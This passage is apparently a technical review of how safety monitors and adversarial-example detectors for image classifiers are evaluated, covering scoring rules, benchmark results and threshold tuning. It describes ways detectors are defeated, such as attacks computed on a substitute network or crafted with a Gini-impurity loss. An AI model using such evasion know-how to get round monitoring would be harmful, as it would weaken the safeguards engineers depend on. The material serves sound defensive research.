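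A second experiment compared six real monitors: the Mahalanobis distance, the box monitor from *Outside the Box*, softmax confidence, energy, and ReAct combined with each of the last two. Guérin and colleagues compared each pair with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between two methods across all scenarios to judge whether one is consistently better. The two scoring rules produced different rankings. The box monitor clearly had the highest recall under OMS scoring, but this was not apparent under OOD scoring. The benefit of adding ReAct was also clearest under OMS scoring. A researcher who relied on OOD results could therefore choose the wrong monitor for catching errors.

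These comparisons somewhat overstate the performance of every monitor except the box, which needs no threshold. The others used the threshold with the best F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall), and finding it requires labelled examples of the threat. A later section covers how to choose a threshold without such examples.

The OMS rule also affects how to train a monitor. If the aim is to recognise images that the classifier handles correctly, then the training images it misclassifies are bad examples. Cheng and colleagues and *Outside the Box* had already left them out, and Guérin and colleagues measured the effect. One of their networks misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, but even a few outliers can greatly enlarge a box. Removing the misclassified images takes almost no extra work, and it raised the box monitor's average recall slightly, from 0.75 to 0.77,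 while rounded precision stayed at 0.68.

### Support from other groups, and some objections

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) independently reached the same conclusion in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. They point out that most papers on OOD detection give preventing classifier failures as their purpose but test something else. The usual OOD test even rewards a method for accepting ordinary images that the classifier gets wrong. They compared methods from several research fields on corrupted images, unfamiliar varieties of known classes, and new classes. Plain softmax confidence, the oldest baseline, performed best overall.

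Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, arrived at the OMS rule under the name "model-specific" detection and tested it on ImageNet classifiers. They wanted to settle a disagreement about images that show a known class in an unfamiliar style, such as a sketch of a dog. *Generalized ODIN* treats such images as OOD. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues that this contradicts the aim of training a model to generalise. Averly and Chao observe that a detector could correctly treat all of these images the same way only if the classifier got all of them right or all of them wrong. Real classifiers get some right and some wrong, so which images to reject depends on the classifier.

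They also found that no single detector was best at detecting all three of new classes, ordinary images that the classifier got wrong, and images in unfamiliar styles that it got wrong. Softmax confidence often beat newer methods on the two kinds of misclassified images. Much of the recent progress on detecting new classes may therefore not carry over to detecting errors.

Existing detectors do not keep the two tasks separate. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) examined seven OOD detection algorithms and found that none could reject a large share of images from new classes without also rejecting a large share of altered images that the classifier got right. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* found that a simple model of low-level image statistics could recognise shifted images almost perfectly, but such a model does not measure whether the classifier can still label them correctly.

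More recent papers have adopted the OMS rule but don't always test it fully. *TrustLoRA* (2025) defines its task as accepting only correctly classified images of known classes, and rejecting both new classes and misclassified images under shifted conditions. *Trust Your Generator* (2024) presents a monitor designed for OMS detection. It builds its test set by blurring, brightening, rotating or adding noise to CIFAR-10 images until the classifier fails. This leaves out altered images that the classifier still gets right, on which an overcautious OOD detector would raise false alarms.

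A drawback of the OMS rule is that it gives every classifier its own test set, and some monitoring methods change how the classifier is trained. Jaeger and colleagues explain that such a method could raise its AUROC by making the classifier worse, if this adds many easily detected errors. They recommend AURC (area under the risk-coverage curve), which is the error rate among accepted images, averaged over all possible thresholds, so lower is better. Suppose a classifier makes four predictions which, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right. Accepting the top one, two, three or four gives error rates of 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, so the AURC is about 0.15. Extra errors tend to raise the AURC even when they are easy to detect, so a method gains less by making the classifier worse.

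Another objection comes from safety engineering. The aircraft landing system from the first section should arguably reject an image taken in fog even if the network finds the runway, because nobody has shown that the network works in fog and one correct answer doesn't change that. Dario and colleagues argue that images outside the specification should not reach the model at all. OMS scoring would count some of these rejections as false alarms. This is a good reason to keep checks on operating conditions, but it doesn't justify using OOD scores to measure how many errors a monitor catches.

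### Measuring the effect on the whole machine

Even OMS scoring treats all errors as equally serious. A car that reads a 30 speed limit as 20 is in much less danger than one that reads a stop sign as a speed limit of 30. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, therefore propose three metrics that measure what a monitor does for the machine around the classifier. They assign each prediction a safety return S and a mission return M, which are the total safety and progress scores that the machine collects afterwards. The metrics are averages over all inputs:

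Safety Gain = average of S(f, m) − S(f)

Residual Hazard = average of S(f*) − S(f, m)

Availability Cost = average of M(f) − M(f, m)

Here f is the classifier alone, (f, m) is the classifier with its monitor, and f* is an imaginary classifier that is always right. Safety Gain is the danger that the monitor removes, and Residual Hazard is the danger that remains. They add up to the danger of using the classifier without a monitor. Availability Cost is the useful work that the monitor prevents.

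In the simplest version, S is 0 when the monitor accepts a wrong prediction and 1 otherwise, while M is 0 when it rejects a correct prediction and 1 otherwise. The metrics then reduce to counts from the confusion matrix, divided by the number of images n:

Safety Gain = TP/n, Residual Hazard = FN/n, Availability Cost = FP/n

The perfect OOD detector in the worked example has a Safety Gain of 0.070, a Residual Hazard of 0.045 and an Availability Cost of 0.030.

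A Safety Gain above zero does not show that a monitor is better than chance, because rejecting images at random also catches some errors. In one demonstration, Guerin and colleagues used a simple CIFAR-10 classifier's internal features to monitor it under changed lighting, and obtained a Safety Gain of 0.074, a Residual Hazard of 0.251 and an Availability Cost of 0.154. The classifier was therefore wrong on 32.5% of images, and the monitor rejected 22.8%. Random rejection at that rate would have an expected Safety Gain of 0.228 × 0.325, which is also 0.074, so the monitor was no better than chance at finding errors. The example was meant only to illustrate the metrics, but other results are worth checking in the same way.

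Dario and colleagues used the metrics to compare three monitors for a network that locates runways in images. Because this is object detection rather than classification, they counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway or marked something else. The first monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the specified approach. The second compares simple image statistics, such as brightness, with those of the training images. The third is a box monitor on the values just before the network's output. The network failed on 20.2% of the 2,212 ordinary test images. The table's final column gives the Safety Gain expected from rejecting the same number of images at random.

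| Monitor | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost | Gain from random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight position | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.041 |
| Image statistics | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.039 |
| Box | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 0.021 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.082 |

The position and image checks were barely better than chance at finding errors. The box monitor caught almost twice as many errors as random rejection would, at less than half the Availability Cost of either of the other two. Together the three monitors caught about half the errors, but also rejected 39% of the images the network got right. Dario and colleagues conclude that this leaves too little availability for safety-critical use.

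On corrupted images the order reversed. With the mildest level of random noise, the network failed on 31.9% of images. The image check rejected nearly every image, so it caught all the errors but also discarded almost all the correct predictions. The box monitor caught only 12% of the errors, slightly fewer than random rejection would. With the strongest noise, the network failed on 81.6% of images and the box monitor caught 6% of the errors. Dario and colleagues suggest that whatever disturbs the network can also disturb a monitor that relies on the network's internal values. They recommend filtering out clearly abnormal images first and using the box monitor on the rest. Monitors can therefore be scored on errors even if some of them are built to look for unusual images.

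All of these results come from evaluating one image at a time. Guerin and colleagues also ran a driving simulation in which a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The car brakes if a network detects a pedestrian in its path. The monitor stops the car if the image loses too much contrast, or if a detected object appears implausibly from one frame to the next. They ran the scene 53 times with disturbances such as smoke, sun flare and noise, and scored the monitor in two ways.

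| Scoring | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor looks good when judged on single images, where it caught about three quarters of the faulty detections and rejected about 9% of the correct ones. But it prevented only half of the car's accidents and reduced availability by 80%.

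The difference arises because consecutive images are not separate events. In the simulation an alarm ends the drive, so an early false alarm loses all the driving time that would have followed. If each good frame had an independent 9% chance of a false alarm, the car would get through 20 frames without one only about 15% of the time, and each run lasted 220 frames. Many detection errors also occur when nobody is in danger, so catching them prevents no accident. The exact figures deserve some caution because accidents would have happened in 15% of the runs without the monitor, which is about eight runs, and because the simulated car stops instantly and never sets off again. A car that could resume driving after a false alarm would lose less time.

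A false alarm can make a machine less safe. In another of their tests, a drone that has lost its position has to choose a place to land. A network labels the ground below, the system picks out areas without roads or buildings, and the monitor checks each one again at higher resolution. If the monitor rejects them all, the drone cuts its motors and opens a parachute where it is. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when scored on each candidate area, but about a third when scored on where the drone would actually land. By the second measure, the Safety Gain was negative on some images because the monitor had rejected a good landing site.

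## What have benchmarks covering both natural and hostile inputs found?

In 2021, Ferreira and colleagues tested three monitors on all five kinds of threat and concluded that the monitors were no more accurate than guessing. Results from later benchmarks are more mixed. Some detectors catch nearly every image from one attack and almost none from another, and some apparent failures probably come from errors in the test.

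### Injecting faults into a classifier

Dependability engineers often test a system by causing faults on purpose and recording what happens, which is called fault injection. The 2021 benchmark adapts a fault-injection method called FARM, which stands for faults, activations, readouts and measures. In a hardware test, the fault might be a flipped bit in memory, and the activation is the workload that makes the computer use that bit. For an image classifier, the faults are the threats, and the activations are the images that expose the classifier to them. The readouts are the classifier's labels and the monitor's decisions, and the measures are the scores calculated from these.

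The benchmark covers the whole process from making the test images to scoring the monitors. Ferreira and colleagues generated 79 test sets from three source datasets, including CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The test sets cover new classes, distributional shift, noise, anomalies and adversarial inputs made with FGSM. One set adds CIFAR-10 photographs to the traffic signs, so a classifier trained on signs is also shown cats and lorries.

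The classifier was LeNet, a small convolutional network designed in the 1990s. Of the three monitors, ALOOC observes the input, the box monitor from *Outside the Box* observes the internal features, and ODIN observes the output.

### Scores close to zero

Under FGSM, the three monitors had these Matthews correlation coefficients (MCC), where 0 is no better than guessing:

| Dataset | MCC of the three monitors |
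|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −0.23, −0.13, 0.06 |
| GTSRB | 0.19, −0.01, 0.11 |

A statistical comparison found no significant difference between the monitors, so the benchmark gives no reason to prefer one of them.

The monitors also lowered performance on clean traffic signs. The classifier alone had an MCC of 0.96 (the coefficient also works for more than two classes), but adding a monitor reduced this to between 0.50 and 0.64 because the monitors discarded many correct labels. ALOOC's strict threshold makes such losses likely. The monitors also use extra time and memory, and ALOOC is far larger than the classifier it monitors.

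An MCC of −0.23 is worse than guessing. On 10,000 images, a guessing monitor's MCC would fall within 0.02 of zero about 95% of the time. A clearly negative score means that the monitor tends to accept the images it should reject, so reversing its decisions would improve it. This can happen if an attack makes the classifier more confident than it is on clean images.

The sign of these scores is less certain than their size, however, because the published precision figures don't seem to define "positive" consistently. On the traffic signs mixed with CIFAR-10 photographs, ODIN's figures appear to use a different definition from the other two monitors' figures. The MCC is safer to use than precision because swapping "safe" and "unsafe" in both the true answers and the monitor's decisions exchanges TP with TN and FP with FN, which leaves the formula unchanged. Swapping them only in the decisions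 would change the MCC's sign but not its size. Either way, all six scores show a weak relationship between what the monitor rejected and what it should have rejected.

Ferreira and colleagues released their code, and rerunning it could settle the matter but would take some work. The repository has 214 dependencies and no licence, according to its index entry, Ecosyste.ms' *PRDC_2021_SUT_module*. The dependencies are fixed at old versions, such as version 2.4.1 of the machine-learning library TensorFlow.

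### How far the result generalises

These three monitors can fairly be called no better than guessing in this set-up, but the result is not good evidence about monitors in general. LeNet is a weak classifier for colour photographs, and a monitor that uses a network's features or outputs is limited by the information in them. ODIN and the box monitor were designed to detect unfamiliar images, not attacks. The thresholds were also improvised, and a monitor that ranks bad images above good ones most of the time can still have an MCC near zero if its threshold rejects almost everything or almost nothing.

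Using FGSM could have made the test too hard or too easy. FGSM leaves some images correctly classified, which complicates scoring, but it was not adaptive, which makes detection easier.

A better check is for other researchers to test the same monitors. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that tunes and compares monitors automatically. It includes 19 monitors, 15 networks and nine datasets, and it generates altered images from any dataset the user supplies. The threats include noise, changes in contrast and brightness, inverted colours, rotation, new classes and FGSM. Azeem and colleagues acknowledge separate research on detecting adversarial examples, and their tool contains monitors from the wider literature rather than specialised attack detectors.

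In one experiment, they tuned four monitors for a small network that classifies handwritten digits, aiming to reject CIFAR-10 photographs while accepting at least 70% of clean digits. None of the monitors was therefore tuned on attacks. The last column below gives the results as an MCC, assuming equal numbers of clean and attacked images.

| Monitor | Clean digits rejected | FGSM images rejected | MCC |
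|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 9% | 16% | 0.11 |
| ODIN | 17% | 13% | −0.05 |
| Gaussian | 29% | 76% | 0.47 |
| Energy | 3% | 63% | 0.63 |

The box monitor and ODIN, two of the three monitors in the 2021 benchmark, again score close to zero. The energy score and the Gaussian monitor, which fits a bell curve to each feature's usual values, do far better than guessing. So the 2021 result holds for the monitors Ferreira and colleagues chose, but a different choice would have led to a different conclusion.

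Poor settings may explain some of the failures. ODIN and the energy score are both calculated from the logits, yet on the same network ODIN's AUROC for FGSM images was 0.48 and the energy score's was 0.94. ODIN needs careful tuning, and bad settings could easily erase the difference between clean and attacked images. Tuning clearly failed for the box monitor, which rejected none of the CIFAR-10 photographs it was being tuned to reject.

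### When a bad score comes from the test

Azeem and colleagues also calculated the AUROC of 19 monitors, counting variants of the same method separately, against 12 threats. Here are some of the results for the digit network:

| Threat | Energy | MaxLogit | GradNorm | Mahalanobis (GPU) | Mahalanobis (CPU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Changed contrast | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
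| Inverted colours | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| FGSM | 0.94 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.62 |

MaxLogit scores an image by its largest logit, which is usually close to the negative of the energy, so the two monitors should rank images almost identically and have similar AUROCs. Instead, their AUROCs add up to 1.00 in every row and for the other seven threats, apart from one sum of 0.99 that rounding can explain. Reversing a score's sign changes an AUROC of a to 1 − a, so the MaxLogit score almost certainly had the wrong sign. Its AUROC of 0.06 against FGSM should probably be 0.94.

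Another problem is that the Mahalanobis monitor's results depended on the processor. Its AUROC for CIFAR-10 photographs was 1.00 on a graphics processor (GPU) and 0.47 on an ordinary processor (CPU). Azeem and colleagues traced this to rounding. The two processors gave feature values that differed by at most a millionth, but the function that estimates the covariance matrix turned these differences into very large ones. A monitor this sensitive to rounding isn't fit for use in a safety-critical machine.

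GradNorm scores an image by the size of the network's gradients. It separated FGSM images from clean digits perfectly, but ranked practically every CIFAR-10 photograph as more familiar than the digits. Reversing the score would correct the ranking of the photographs but make the detector miss the FGSM images. An engineer who chose GradNorm for its performance on attacks would therefore get a monitor that accepts photographs as digits.

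Azeem and colleagues conclude that no monitor handles every threat well and that users should first decide which threats matter to them. That seems right, although some of the disagreement in their results comes from reversed scores. Their network is also tiny, with three layers of 100 neurons, and digit classifiers are unusually easy to protect, as the next benchmark shows.

### Eight detectors against many attacks

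Security researchers have mostly tested many attacks and no natural threats, the opposite of the dependability benchmarks. Aldahdooh and colleagues compared eight detectors on digits, house numbers, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs. The attacker knew nothing about the detectors. In the main test, the attacks used the classifier's gradients, and the detectors had to recognise the attacked images that fooled the classifier.

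These are the results for CIFAR-10, over 18 combinations of attack and perturbation budget:

| Detector | What it checks | Average detection rate | Lowest to highest | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KD+BU | Whether the features are typical, and whether the prediction is stable when parts of the network are switched off | 46% | 0–100% | 4% |
| LID | Distances to neighbouring images in the feature space | 67% | 0–99% | 10% |
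| NSS | Statistics of the pixels that are regular in natural images | 48% | 5–100% | 7% |
| Feature squeezing | Whether removing detail changes the prediction | 44% | 0–78% | 5% |
| MagNet | How well a second network rebuilds the image | 10% | 0–100% | 1% |
| DNR | Confidence of extra classifiers attached to several layers | 27% | 4–53% | 10% |
| SFAD | Confidence and agreement of extra classifiers | 52% | 11–95% | 11% |
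| NIC | Whether each layer's values, and the changes between layers, are typical | 79% | 44–100% | 10% |

The averages are well above the false positive rates, so all eight detectors do better than guessing overall. But the averages depend on which attacks Aldahdooh and colleagues included, and an attacker would choose the one that the detector misses most often. Only NIC performs reasonably well against the attack it handles worst, and it still misses more than half of the images from that attack.

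Feature squeezing did better against a faint attack, and NSS did better against a strong one. Against PGD with a small L1 budget, feature squeezing detected 76% of attacked images and NSS detected 5%. Against PGD with an L∞ budget of 16/255, feature squeezing detected 0.2% and NSS detected 93%. Squeezing can remove a faint pattern but not a strong one, and if the pattern survives, the prediction stays the same and the detector accepts the image. NSS detects an attack only if it changes the pixels enough to disturb their usual statistics.

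Rejecting an image when either feature squeezing or NSS flags it would catch at most 59% of images attacked by PGD with an L2 budget of 0.5, and could reject up to 12% of clean images. Feature squeezing caught only 45% of the attacked images because the perturbation is too strong for it, and NSS caught only 14% because the perturbation is too faint for it to detect reliably.

Aldahdooh and colleagues trained a separate version of KD+BU and LID for each attack, an advantage that an engineer would lack. Even so, both detectors failed in another test, in which the attacker computed the attacks on a substitute network. The substitute was identical to the real network except for an extra dropout layer, which randomly switches off some values during training. LID caught 94% of the PGD images made with the real network and an L∞ budget of 8/255, but only 3% of those made with the substitute. KD+BU's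 detection rate fell from 92% to 2%. Both detectors had apparently learned to recognise traces of an attack on one particular network.

Results on digits were a poor guide to results on photographs. MagNet's average detection rate was 79% on digits, 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on Tiny-ImageNet. Feature squeezing's rate fell from 95% to 44% to 29% on the same datasets. The energy score's good result on digits in *Monitizer* may therefore not carry over to photographs.

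NIC is the exception, with detection rates of 100%, 79% and 100% on the same three datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet it caught every attacked image from all 21 attack settings, including four attacks that do not use gradients, while rejecting 10% of clean images. No other detector's results were nearly as uniform. NIC may be very good at detecting attacks, or it may be picking up some difference in how the clean and attacked images were stored or processed. Passing clean images through the software used for the attacked images, with a perturbation of zero, would be one way to find out.

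Aldahdooh and colleagues also rated NIC high for training effort, storage and delay, and left it out of the substitute-network test because of its complexity. DNR was too slow to train on Tiny-ImageNet. Feature squeezing needs hardly any training or storage, but it has to run the classifier again on each squeezed image.

### Scoring a detector by its worst attack

*MEAD* attacks each test image in several ways and counts the image as detected only if the detector catches every attempt that fools the classifier. This rule is stricter than averaging over attacks. If a detector caught each of four attacks 90% of the time and its misses were independent, it would catch all four on only 66% of images.

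Some of the attacks differ only in the quantity that the attacker maximises. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which rises as the probability of the correct class falls. Maximising it tends to push an image well into the region of a wrong class. *MEAD* adds three others, including the Gini impurity:

Gini(x′) = 1 − √( Σ pᵢ(x′)² )

With two classes, this is 0.29 when the probabilities are equal and 0.01 when they are 0.99 and 0.01. Maximising it therefore moves the image towards equal probabilities. The predicted label may change, but the image stays close to the decision boundary, where many ordinary images also lie.

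This change greatly affected feature squeezing. Against PGD on CIFAR-10, averaged over seven L1 budgets, its AUROC was 0.93 when the attack used cross-entropy and 0.74 when it used the Gini impurity. To catch 95% of the attacked images, it had to reject 25% of clean images with cross-entropy and 68% with the Gini impurity. LID was instead weaker against cross-entropy, with an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.89 for the Gini impurity. A paper that tested PGD with only one of these losses could make either detector look better, depending on which it chose.

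Over all groups of attacks, the five detectors had these results:

| Detector | AUROC, digits | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | Clean CIFAR-10 images rejected when catching 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | 0.91 | 0.72 | 66% |
| Feature squeezing | 0.73 | 0.66 | 74% |
| MagNet | 0.93 | 0.65 | 70% |
| LID | 0.85 | 0.64 | 82% |
| KD+BU | 0.52 | 0.53 | 95% |

KD+BU was close to chance on both datasets. Unlike Aldahdooh and colleagues, *MEAD* trained the detectors that need attacked images on a single attack, PGD with an L∞ budget of about 8/255. This is more realistic and explains some of the drop in performance. When an attacker could use other methods, detectors trained on attacks, except for NSS, did little better than those trained only on clean images.

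The strict rule makes some comparisons unfair. The L∞ group contains more attacks at a given budget than the L1 group, which gives a detector more chances to fail, so it is hard to tell whether L∞ attacks are harder to detect. The combined score can also be slightly better than the score for a single attack. For feature squeezing with L1 budgets, it was 0.75, against 0.74 for the Gini impurity attack alone. This can happen because, if the Gini attack fails on an image but three others succeed and are all detected, the image counts as a success for the detector in the combined test but is left out of the Gini test.

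Some of the budgets are also very large. An L∞ budget of 0.5 lets an attacker shift every pixel by half the brightness range, which a person would notice immediately. Large changes were generally easier to detect, so removing these budgets would probably make the average results worse.

### What newer work adds

According to Azeem and colleagues, OpenOOD, the best-known benchmark for unfamiliar images, pairs each familiar dataset with several unfamiliar ones but does not generate altered images. Its rankings are therefore evidence only of how well monitors detect new classes and similar threats, and reveal little about how well they detect attacks.

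In *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers*, Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that combines many uncertainty measures and needs no access to the classifier's internal values. They tested it with more than 20 classifiers on 35 image and tabular datasets. The monitor consistently rejected a significant share of errors, and in some cases all of them. Khokhar and colleagues treat rejecting ordinary errors, unknown inputs and fake inputs (which include attacks) as three separate tasks, so success at rejecting ordinary errors doesn't show that a monitor can reject fake inputs.

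*TERMon* (2026), a monitor for small devices, allows a more direct comparison with the 2021 results. It checks eight statistics of a CIFAR-10 network's behaviour and sets its threshold to reject 1% of clean images. A more elaborate reference detector rejected only 4.9% of images of house numbers using the same eight statistics, and 5.4% using 232 features. Most FGSM and PGD images also passed. With equal numbers of clean images and house numbers, a detection rate of 4.9% gives an MCC of 0.12, about as low as in the 2021 benchmark.

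Such a weak detector may still be useful if a threat persists. It would raise about 10 alarms over 1,000 clean images and about 49 over 1,000 house numbers. A system that counts alarms would soon detect the change, even though the detector would miss most of the individual images. This works for fog or a failing sensor, but it may not work against an attacker, who may need to fool the classifier only once.

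*Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025) avoids detection errors by comparing inputs with each other instead of judging each one alone. Its tool, Clemont, raises an alarm when a classifier has given different outputs for two similar inputs. This check is correct by design, so the evaluation measures only time and memory. Most tests ran on laptops with 8 GB of memory, but large ImageNet images needed machines with 256 GB. The guarantee covers only pairs of inputs that the monitor has received, so Clemont has nothing to compare an attacked image with unless a similar clean one also arrives. Even then, the alarm does not show which of the two labels is wrong.

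Detectors built for attacks are now tested more thoroughly on unfamiliar attacks. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains its detector on PGD images and tests it, without retraining, on four other families of attack, including AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. The detector uses a vision-language model, a network that handles both images and text. It had high AUROCs on three datasets when trained and tested on the same attack, and the tests on other attacks indicate that it does not rely only on traces of PGD. Unlike the benchmarks above, the evaluation also includes an adaptive attack.

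### The benchmarks side by side

| Work | Threats | Attacks | Adaptive? | Main metric | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferreira and colleagues' 2021 benchmark | All five kinds | FGSM | No | MCC | Three monitors did no better than guessing |
| Aldahdooh and colleagues | Attacks only | FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and others | No | Detection rate and false positive rate | Average detection on CIFAR-10 ranged from 10% to 79% |
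| *MEAD* | Attacks only | Similar range, scored by the worst | No | AUROC | The best detector reached 0.72 on CIFAR-10 |
| Azeem and colleagues | Noise, altered images, new classes, attacks | FGSM | No | AUROC | No monitor was best against every threat |
| *TERMon* | New classes, attacks | FGSM, PGD | No | Detection rate at 1% false positives | Most unfamiliar and attacked images passed |
| *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* | Attacks only | PGD, Carlini-Wagner, AutoAttack and two others | Yes | AUROC | The detector also recognised attacks absent from its training |

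Studies that cover natural threats use only one or two simple attacks, while those with many attacks leave out natural threats. Guérin and colleagues' comparison, described in the previous section, comes closest to covering both, with three attacks among its nine threat sets, but those attacks were not adaptive either. So it is still unclear whether any one monitor can handle fog, new objects and a determined attacker at an acceptable false-alarm rate.

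The non-adaptive results are best read as upper limits on how well a detector would do against an attacker who knows about it, because that attacker can still choose whichever attack in these tests works best. For feature squeezing on CIFAR-10, the detection rate would be at most 0.2% with an L∞ budget of 16/255, even without an attack designed against it.

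## How should the alarm threshold be set when the threat is unknown?

Engineers have to set a monitor's threshold before deployment, without seeing the threats it will face. The AUROC gives them little help because it summarizes performance across all possible thresholds. Experiments suggest tuning the threshold on clean images when the threat is unknown. When attacks are rare, though, false alarms become the main constraint. Most statistical guarantees for thresholds also do not limit how many attacks the monitor misses.

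### One threshold for every threat

The best threshold can differ between threats, but a monitor in use has to apply the same one to every input. Benchmarks often hide this problem by choosing a new threshold for each set of unfamiliar images, as Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) point out in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues measured the effect with ODIN on a CIFAR-10 network. They tried two thresholds and kept each fixed across three sets of unfamiliar images. The first rejects 5% of clean images. The second balances misses against false alarms on CIFAR-100, which they left out of the final test.

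| Unfamiliar images | AUROC | Missed, first threshold | Missed, second threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.99 | 4% | 0.5% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.98 | 11% | 2% |
| House numbers | 0.90 | 51% | 17% |

Even with an AUROC of 0.90, the detector misses half of the house-number images at the first threshold. At the second, it catches most of them but rejects 20% of clean images.

### Four ways to tune a threshold

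Dang and colleagues compared tuning methods on 24 monitors. They applied the Mahalanobis distance, the box monitor, softmax confidence and energy to two networks for each of three datasets. As in Guérin and colleagues' comparison, the nine threats were three sets of new classes, three changes in appearance and three attacks (FGSM, PGD and DeepFool). For each threat, they tuned the threshold on four different sets:

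- clean images only
- clean images and the threat used in the test
- clean images and the eight other threats
- clean images and all nine threats.

Each test used clean images and a single threat, and no image appeared in both tuning and testing. With OMS scoring, the threshold could be tuned on clean images alone because the networks misclassified between 7% and 27% of them.

The tuning procedure tries every possible threshold and keeps the one with the best result on a chosen measure. Dang and colleagues began with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

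F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

In 116 of 864 runs, choosing the threshold with the highest F1 on the tuning set led to every test image being rejected. The cause was an imbalance between correct and wrong predictions in the tuning sets. Suppose a set contains 800 wrong predictions and 200 correct ones. A monitor that rejects 640 of the wrong predictions and 40 of the correct ones has an F1 of 0.86. Rejecting everything gives 0.89, so the procedure selects a threshold that does this, even though the machine then cannot work.

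They tried two remedies. One was to repeat examples of the rarer kind until the set was roughly balanced. The other was to replace F1 with the geometric mean of recall and specificity, where specificity is one minus the false positive rate:

g-mean = √( recall × (1 − false positive rate) )

In the example, the useful monitor has a g-mean of 0.80, while one that rejects everything has a g-mean of 0. Running all the tests with both remedies produced 1,728 outcomes.

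Tuning the threshold on clean images and the target threat worked best. Adding the other eight threats made the results worse. With those eight in the tuning set, including the target threat made no significant difference, because its images were too small a part of the mix.

When the target threat was missing, using other threats to set the threshold helped with balanced F1 but did harm with the g-mean. Dang and colleagues therefore compared other threats with balanced F1 against clean images with the g-mean. Clean images with the g-mean gave higher g-mean scores in the test, with no significant difference in F1. They are therefore the better choice for an unknown threat, although the statistical tests show only which method wins more consistently and don't measure the size of its advantage.

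Using the Mahalanobis distance to detect FGSM attacks on a CIFAR-10 network shows how much the threshold can matter. The AUROC is 0.85 in every row.

| Tuning set | Measure | Errors caught | Correct predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Balanced F1 | 97% | 45% |
| Clean and FGSM | Balanced F1 | 91% | 32% |
| Clean and other threats | Balanced F1 | 94% | 35% |
| Clean | g-mean | 91% | 32% |
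| Clean and FGSM | g-mean | 88% | 29% |
| Clean and other threats | g-mean | 61% | 16% |

Dang and colleagues picked this case because the results varied so much, so it is not typical. They suggest that the other threats are a poor guide for tuning because they are too diverse. Those threats include very odd-looking images that the classifier gets right and barely changed ones that it gets wrong, so the scores of right and wrong predictions overlap more during tuning than they will in the test.

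Even the threshold tuned on FGSM itself rejects at least 29% of correct predictions. The g-mean gives the detection rate and the false positive rate equal weight, however rare errors are. The usual threshold in the literature, which accepts 95% of correct predictions, did worse on recall, F1 and the g-mean across the experiments but better on precision. An engineer who can tolerate only a few false alarms might prefer it.

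### Why published results can be too good

Many researchers split a set of threatening images in half, tune the threshold on one half and test on the other. No image appears in both halves, but Dang and colleagues note that this is still the same as tuning on the target threat, which gave the best results in their experiments. The result is a fair estimate of performance against a threat that engineers can name in advance, but it is too optimistic for one they cannot. When ODIN is tested on house numbers, a threshold chosen on the house numbers themselves gives 18.5% misses and 18.5% false alarms, a balance that neither of the thresholds set in advance achieved.

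Choosing a threshold on the test images is a more basic mistake. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, list it among ten common pitfalls. They reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three of the pitfalls in every one. They could not always tell whether a paper had made this mistake, because some papers did not describe their tuning.

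Tuning the threshold on a separate validation set avoids reusing test images, but it does not make the threat unknown. For that, researchers have to leave entire threats out of the tuning. Engineers can also reduce the number of unknown threats. In their survey, Ferreira and colleagues recommend testing a monitor on every threat that a safety analysis identifies. If the analysis identifies fog, engineers can collect foggy images and tune on them. Attackers are harder to prepare for this way because they can read the list of identified threats and use something else.

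### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack, and a monitor detects 95% of attacks with a false positive rate of 5%. Among a million inputs there are 100 attacks and 999,900 clean images. The monitor catches 95 attacks and raises 49,995 false alarms. The chance that an alarm is real is

P(attack | alarm) = 95 / (95 + 49,995) = 0.0019

so somebody would have to check about 527 alarms for each attack they found. Raising the detection rate to 100% would catch only five more attacks. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would remove all but about 100 of the false alarms, and nearly half of the remaining alarms would be real.

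When attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even if a detector catches 95% of attacks and has a false positive rate of only 5%. People tend to overlook this, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999) applied it to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, using the example of a small network that produces a million log entries a day, of which 20 come from intrusions. Even if a detector catches every intrusive entry, it needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real, and Axelsson expected staff to learn to ignore such a system.

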